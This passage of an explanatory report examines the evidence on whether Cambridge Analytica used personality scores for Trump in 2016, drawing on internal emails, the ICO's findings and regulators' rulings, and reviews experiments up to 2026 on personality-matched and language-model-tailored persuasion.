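These categories were based on candidate preference and likelihood of voting, not personality scores. Those are the two axes of the debrief's chart of the same eight groups, and "Core Clinton", "Persuasion" and "Deterrence" are areas on it. Race is not an axis, but Black Americans vote heavily Democratic, so a group defined partly by support for Clinton would include many of them even if nobody had selected by race. Whether the campaign tried to keep these people from voting is a serious question, but it could have done so without knowing anything about their personalities.

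### The super PAC

The firm's second client on Trump's side was Make America Number 1, a super PAC that the Mercers financed. The group had supported Cruz under another name, and in June 2016 it switched to attacking Clinton. The firm said the group paid it a total of $5,593,648, nearly as much as Trump's campaign did.

A message that Robert Murtfeld of SCL sent on 6 March 2017, after the New York Times article, casts doubt on the claim that nobody used psychographics for Trump. Writing to an executive at an investment firm, Murtfeld agreed that the Trump campaign "only used tone analysis and persuasion scores", which estimate how open a voter is to changing sides. But he added that the work for the super PAC "used psychographics throughout". Murtfeld's firm did not want to advertise this because the project was called Defeat Crooked Hillary.

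The firm's report to the super PAC, written in November 2016, describes much less than that. The firm used models of how much people liked Trump and Clinton, and how likely they were to vote, to choose its main audience of about 9 million. To choose messages, it used polls, issue models and surveys of people who had seen the advertisements. In the work the report describes, the firm used personality scores only in two tests of email subject lines. Murtfeld was defending the company to an outsider and may have exaggerated, or the report may have left things out.

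Both tests concerned people with high neuroticism scores. In the first, the firm wrote a subject line to reassure people who worry, "Preserve Freedom and Overcome Hillary's Candidacy", and sent it to people with and without high scores. Those with high scores opened the email 20% more often. In the second, the firm tried three kinds of subject line on people with high scores only. Frightening lines ("Electing Hillary destroys our nation") got 10% more opens than a generic line and nearly 20% more than reassuring ones ("Calm the storm, stop Hillary").

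The firm presented both results as proof that psychographic profiling works, but they conflict. If fear beat the generic line by 10% and reassurance by nearly 20%, then reassurance did about 8% worse than the generic line among the people the firm had designed it for. The higher opening rate in the first test may only mean that those people opened more of the group's emails whatever the subject line. The firm did not try the frightening line on people with low scores, so it may have worked just as well on everyone else. The report also doesn't give the number of emails sent, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Higher opening rates also don't show that the emails changed anyone's vote.

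The same report contains the firm's boldest claim about the result, that "we can reasonably argue" Trump would not have won Michigan without its advertising. Late in the race the super PAC received a donation for immediate use, and from 4 November the firm spent it in Michigan on advertisements that had done well in other states. Tracking polls there moved from Trump trailing by about five points to roughly a tie, and he won the state by 47.6% to 47.3%. With a margin that small, the advertisements might have decided the result, but so might almost anything else. The firm's graph of the polls shows only that they moved while the advertisements were running, and the firm had no similar state without the advertisements for comparison.

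Campaign Legal Center used the papers to argue that the firm had illegally coordinated the super PAC's work with the campaign's. The papers were part of a 757-page release on the Internet Archive, according to the group's *Newly Published Cambridge Analytica Documents Show Unlawful Support for Trump in 2016*. The FEC's commissioners voted 6-0 to close the case, according to *MUR #7147*. In the separate case that also covered Bolton, the FEC found "reason to believe" that the firm, Nix and Wylie had broken the ban on foreigners taking part in American elections. That finding is the threshold for opening an investigation, not a verdict, and the FEC later dismissed the matter. Phillips's 2019 opinion for the Federal Trade Commission dealt with the deception of Facebook users. Neither agency ruled on whether anyone had used personality scores to help Trump.

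### Wylie, Kaiser and the ICO

Christopher Wylie told the Observer in March 2018 that the firm had harvested millions of Facebook profiles and built models to "target their inner demons". He said the whole company was built on this. Wylie knew firsthand how SCL had obtained the data and what it planned to do with them. But he left in 2014, before the firm worked for Trump, so his account is better evidence about the firm's plans than about the 2016 campaign.

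Brittany Kaiser, formerly the firm's director of programme development, worked there until 2018. She told the same parliamentary committee that April that the firm and its partners had run other quizzes with a Facebook login besides Kogan's. Nix had said that such a login only saved people from typing their name and email address. If Kaiser was right, the firm may have had more data for its models than GSR delivered. Some of the internal documents, including a copy of Murtfeld's email, also came through Kaiser, and they have been more useful on the Trump question than her testimony.

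The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, seized equipment under a search warrant and reported its final conclusions in a letter to Parliament on 2 October 2020. The ICO (2020) reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Its staff tried to reconstruct from this material how the firm had collected, combined and used people's data, but some devices were damaged or encrypted, the firm had kept poor records, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

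Among the papers was evidence of what the firm held in September 2015. Its marketing promised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. These are the main sets of data about individuals:

| Data | Data points per person | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
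| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone in all five sets would have had 4,130 data points, and someone in only the first two would have had 550. Tens of millions of adults may not have appeared in any of them. The ICO, which did not have a full list, wrote that the advertised figure "may have been an exaggeration".

Only about one data point in 400 was psychographic, even for the people the firm knew most about. The letter has no breakdown of the ten psychographic data points, but they may have been five trait scores and the confidence level Kogan attached to each. The figure of 30 million matches Kogan's account of what he delivered.

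According to the letter, GSR's deliveries began in autumn 2014 with four waves covering about 2.1 million voters, and later grew to 30 million. Some scores may therefore have been ready for Bolton's super PAC to use before the midterm elections, but probably only a small share.

The ICO found little special about the firm's methods. For most of its modelling, the firm used free, popular software libraries, such as scikit, and tried different kinds of model until it found the one that predicted best on a given dataset, much as any competent data scientist would have. The models had some success with the people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone new was "likely much lower". Kosinski and colleagues had guarded against this problem by testing their equations on volunteers whose data they hadn't used to build them. The ICO didn't publish an accuracy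 figure, so its judgment is consistent with Kogan's correlation of about 0.3 but doesn't confirm it.

The ICO found internal messages in which the firm's employees, too, doubted how accurate and reliable the work was and worried about the gap between it and what the leadership was telling the public. These messages are more persuasive than most of what people said in 2018, because the staff were writing to each other and not defending themselves to investigators.

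Some press coverage treated the letter as clearing the firm, and critics objected. The ICO concluded that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. But it understood that American campaigns had used at least some of GSR's data or the models built from them, and it suspected that this included the 2016 presidential election. It could not tell from the digital evidence whether any particular part of a campaign had used GSR's data, or which data. Cruz also ran in 2016, so the suspicion could be correct even if Trump's campaign never used the scores.

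The firm could have used the Facebook data for Trump, because some of it remained on the firm's systems throughout the campaign. After Facebook told the firm to delete the data, staff searched the servers in early 2016 and removed what they found, but in April 2017 they were still deleting material, including a database called "kogan_import". The data could also have been useful without personality scores. The firm had used GSR's data to predict how partisan people were, drawing on likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association", and applied the resulting scores to everyone in its database.

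In one sentence of its letter, the ICO said it had recovered evidence suggesting that the firm had used similar models, based on predicted personality traits and other measures, with RNC data. This is the finding that fits least well with Nix's denial. Trump's campaign said that it ran mainly on RNC data, so this may be evidence of personality targeting for Trump. But the models may equally predate the firm's work for him, because DataTrust, the company that manages the Republican Party's voter file, was already one of the firm's suppliers in September 2015, when its presidential clients were Cruz and Carson. The ICO did not date the models or name the campaign they were for.

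## Tests of whether matching messages to personality persuades, 2017 to 2026

Cambridge Analytica's method could win votes only if four conditions held. Its personality scores had to be accurate enough to tell people apart. People with different personalities had to react differently to the same message. The campaign had to get each message to its intended audience. Finally, the matched messages together had to persuade more people than the single best message would have if everyone had received it. This last condition is easy to overlook because a tailored message can persuade more people than a badly chosen one but fewer than a good untailored one.

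A made-up example shows how much the conditions depend on one another. Suppose a campaign has a frightening ad and a calm one, which win equal support among people of average neuroticism. Each additional standard deviation of neuroticism raises support for the frightening ad by two percentage points relative to the calm one. If the campaign knew everyone's neuroticism exactly, it could send each person the better ad and win 0.8 points more support than with either ad alone. With scores that correlate with the trait at 0.3, Kogan's figure for GSR, the gain would fall to 0.24 points.

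If the frightening ad were also one point better with the average person, the campaign could send it to everyone. Using perfect scores to choose who got which ad would add 0.4 points to that. Scores like GSR's would add about 0.01, and only if the campaign sent the calm ad to just the 5% of people with the lowest scores. If it instead split the public in half by score and sent each half a different ad, it would do about a quarter of a point worse than if it had sent everyone the frightening ad. Kogan's remark that using the scores "could realistically only hurt" would be true of that campaign.

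### Selling beauty products and games on Facebook

Kosinski and Stillwell, two of the psychologists who had shown that likes predict personality, later helped test whether advertisers could exploit this. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to work out the average trait scores of the people who liked each page, and chose pages with the highest and lowest averages. For example, people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" went into the introverted audience, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" went into the extraverted one.

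This method used only one like per person, so the researchers thought fuller profiles could produce larger effects than they found. It also required no names, voter files or personality scores, which supports Kogan's argument that Facebook's ordinary tools could already target people by personality.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. The researchers designed some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to extraverted and introverted audiences. Women who saw a matching ad were no more likely to click on it, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy something. There were only 390 purchases among 3.1 million women. Matching raised purchases from about 10 per 100,000 women to about 15.

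The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app. People who saw a matching ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install.

These ratios compare matching ads with mismatched ones. An advertiser who knew nothing about anyone's personality would instead show everyone the same ad. The published counts can be used to check how well that would have worked. The table gives purchases from the retailer, or installs of the app, per 100,000 people reached.

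| Audience | Matching ad | Other ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (retailer) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (app) | 478 | 537 |

With audiences of equal size, showing every woman the introverts' ad would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 from matching. The gain from matching falls from 54% to 11%, and with so few purchases it could be chance. Matching gained nothing for the crossword app, because the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences. Byron Sharp and colleagues argued in 2018 that the findings refuted psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues rejected that reading in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018).

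The third campaign, which promoted a puzzle game to players of similar games, did use an ordinary ad for comparison. These players were introverted on average. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", while the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" and suggested a puzzle to wind down with. Of the people reached, 0.37% installed the game after the tailored ad, compared with 0.32% after the usual one. The tailored ad might simply have been better, although the researchers reported further evidence that this did not fully explain the difference.

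Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection in 2018 that Facebook had helped to decide who saw which ad. Facebook fills each ad space through an auction that takes account of how likely the person is to respond to each ad. Even within the introverted audience, the women who saw one ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other, such as in their readiness to buy. That difference, rather than the match with personality, could have caused the extra purchases.

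In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues acknowledged that systems that select who sees each ad can threaten field studies, but thought they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The design of the first two campaigns partly supports this view. If Facebook had found better customers for one of the ads, that ad would have done better with both audiences, and the advantage would largely have cancelled out. But Facebook's system can select people differently for each combination of ad and audience, so the design does not remove the problem.

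The problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared one ad campaign with another on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation on some characteristic. In tests that withheld an ad from a random control group, the figure was 0.16%. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, and the fifth was Gordon. The data come from 2025, so they cannot show how unbalanced the 2017 audiences were, but the 2017 experiments also compared ads with other ads and had no such control group.

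### What personality adds to a voter file

Political campaigns already know a good deal about voters without personality scores, as Eitan Hersh, a political scientist who had studied campaign databases, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2018. *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (Hersh, 2018) uses boat ownership as an example. Boat owners are more likely to be Republicans, but if a campaign knows that someone is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside town, it already expects him to be a Republican, and knowing that he owns a boat adds nothing. Likes and personality scores could have the same weakness.

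Hersh also expected the personality scores to be wrong often. Campaign models that predict whether a voter is Black or Hispanic are wrong about 25% to 30% of the time, even though names and addresses make that prediction relatively easy. In experiments with a colleague, Hersh had found that voters rated a candidate lower after receiving a message meant for another group, which often cancelled the gains from reaching the right people. But those messages appealed openly to groups such as gun owners or members of a religion. A relaxed person who gets a frightening ad may not realise that it was meant for someone else, so misjudging a voter's personality could do the candidate less harm.

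Hersh thought Nix's example from Iowa had another flaw. Nix counted people as persuadable if they were likely to vote and the firm did not know whom they would support. Many such people have already made up their minds, but the campaign can't tell which way. Because ballots are secret, the campaign also can't easily find out afterwards whose vote it changed.

Hersh did think some Facebook data would help campaigns, such as a person's stated ideology in the many states that do not record voters' parties. This fits the firm's use of GSR's data to predict how partisan people were, but it has nothing to do with neuroticism or openness. Hersh had not tested the firm's messages and described his scepticism as highly uncertain.

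### Political advertisements

Matching political ads to personality may add little to their effect. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, writes that research has consistently found the effects of political ads to be small and uniform. If everyone reacts alike, the same ad works best for everyone, and even perfectly accurate personality scores would not help a campaign choose which ad to show each person.

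Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how much a campaign could gain from the differences that do exist. According to MIT News' *Study*, they made video ads about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, in 2022, more than 23,000 people watched one of the ads or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used a machine learning model to work out from people's answers which ads suited which people. In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad, or only the basic information.

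Choosing ads by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Adding more attributes, up to four, brought no further gain. MIT News mentions party, ideology, age and moral values, the last of which is closest to psychographics. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

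This is good evidence that targeting can beat the best single message, but it does little to support the firm's claims. Many voter files list party, and the firm was selling something more complex. Tappin's team also used its results to work out which ad suited whom, whereas the firm seems to have relied mostly on psychological theory.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky ran four studies on personality for *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). They used a language model to estimate how much each of ten real political ads from Facebook in Britain would appeal to people high in openness. In the first two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive the ads were from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions about their own openness. For each standard deviation of distance between a person's openness and the ad's estimated openness, the rating fell by 0.07 in one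 study and 0.08 in the other.

The ten ads were about different things, so politics may explain some of this effect. Conservatives, who tend to be less open, may have preferred the conservative ads. The other two studies, with about 800 people each, dealt with this problem better by having GPT-3 or ChatGPT write two versions of the same ad, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was 0.01 with GPT-3, which could be chance, and 0.03 with ChatGPT.

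Simchon and colleagues called the effects small but argued that they add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale, which is much weaker evidence of influence than a changed vote. In a meta-analysis they cited, such ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.41, with attitudes or intentions. Their comparison was also between well-matched and badly matched ads, not between well-matched ads and the best single ad for everyone. They measured openness with a questionnaire, and a campaign using GSR's scores would have matched people much less accurately.

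### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate message for every voter was impractical in 2016, but large language models can now do it at low cost. Many recent experiments use these models. Most do not consider personality, but several compare tailored messages with a generic one, which the advertising studies often did not do.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had a model write iPhone ads for different Big Five personality traits. People rated an ad as more effective when it matched their own openness or extraversion. With the ad for extraverts, people were willing to pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. Again, the traits came from a questionnaire and the ads were for a product.

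Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made the clearest comparison with a generic message, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In their study, 8,587 Americans reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party, but not personality. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues, using between one and nine of their facts for some people, false facts for others, and no facts for the rest. A control group read nothing.

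On average, the tailored arguments raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. On support for NATO, the generic argument gained 8.4 points, arguments fitted to the right facts gained 5.6, and those fitted to false facts gained 1.0. Without the generic argument for comparison, tailoring would have wrongly appeared to be an advantage, which is the weakness of experiments that compare only matched and mismatched ads. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 may have inaccurately represented what people in each group believed, or relied on stereotypes.

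A conversation gives the model more chances to adapt. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents demographic facts about the person they were debating. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. That figure reflects both the model's skill at arguing and the benefit of knowing about the person.

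Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported that the difference was statistically significant. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that this result came from a calculation error. Giving GPT-4 the facts raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by an estimated 48.7%, but the plausible range ran from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. With an average of 75 people in each of the 12 conditions, the study was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

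Other experiments point to a modest benefit at most. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customised messages nor conversations were demonstrably better than a single generic message. In a larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss political issues with various models. They tried both instructing and training the models to tailor arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions, but again not to their personality. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), tailoring had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy.

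Research from 2026 has not settled whether tailored messages persuade better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes both successes for tailored messages and large studies that found little benefit over strong generic ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) tested persuasive texts on ten political topics, all tailored to people's age, gender, education and politics. It compared these texts only with neutral ones, so it can't show what the tailoring added. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two of the main earlier studies included no models newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta. Later models may be better at tailoring, but Cambridge Analytica had no such models in 2016.

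### From opinions to votes

Matz's and Simchon's studies are the most relevant to Cambridge Analytica, but each tested only part of what the firm sold. Matz inferred personality from Facebook likes and counted real purchases, but the ads were for products, not candidates. Simchon's experiments matched political ads to personality, but they used questionnaire scores and measured people's opinions of the ads. A fair test for a campaign would use predicted personality scores, randomly show voters either the matched ad or the best single ad, and compare whether and how they voted.

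*Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of an AI system. These variations changed how much people trusted the system, but did not consistently change whether they donated.

Some researchers have measured turnout, which is public, but have not used personality. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) examined real ads that discouraged people from voting. According to PsyPost, the researchers linked records of the ads people saw to official voting records. Because the sponsors chose whom to target, people who saw the ads may already have differed from those who did not.

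Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, avoided that problem by studying 2 million voters in five battleground states. For eight months before the 2020 election, an $8.9 million programme showed the treatment group social media ads against Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads had no detectable effect on average turnout, and the differences between groups of voters were modest. The experiment could not measure whom people voted for, so it does not rule out persuasion. But if even a long and expensive campaign has a small effect, better matching would add little in absolute terms. An advantage of 70%, as in Tappin's experiment, would turn a gain of 0.1 points into 0.17.
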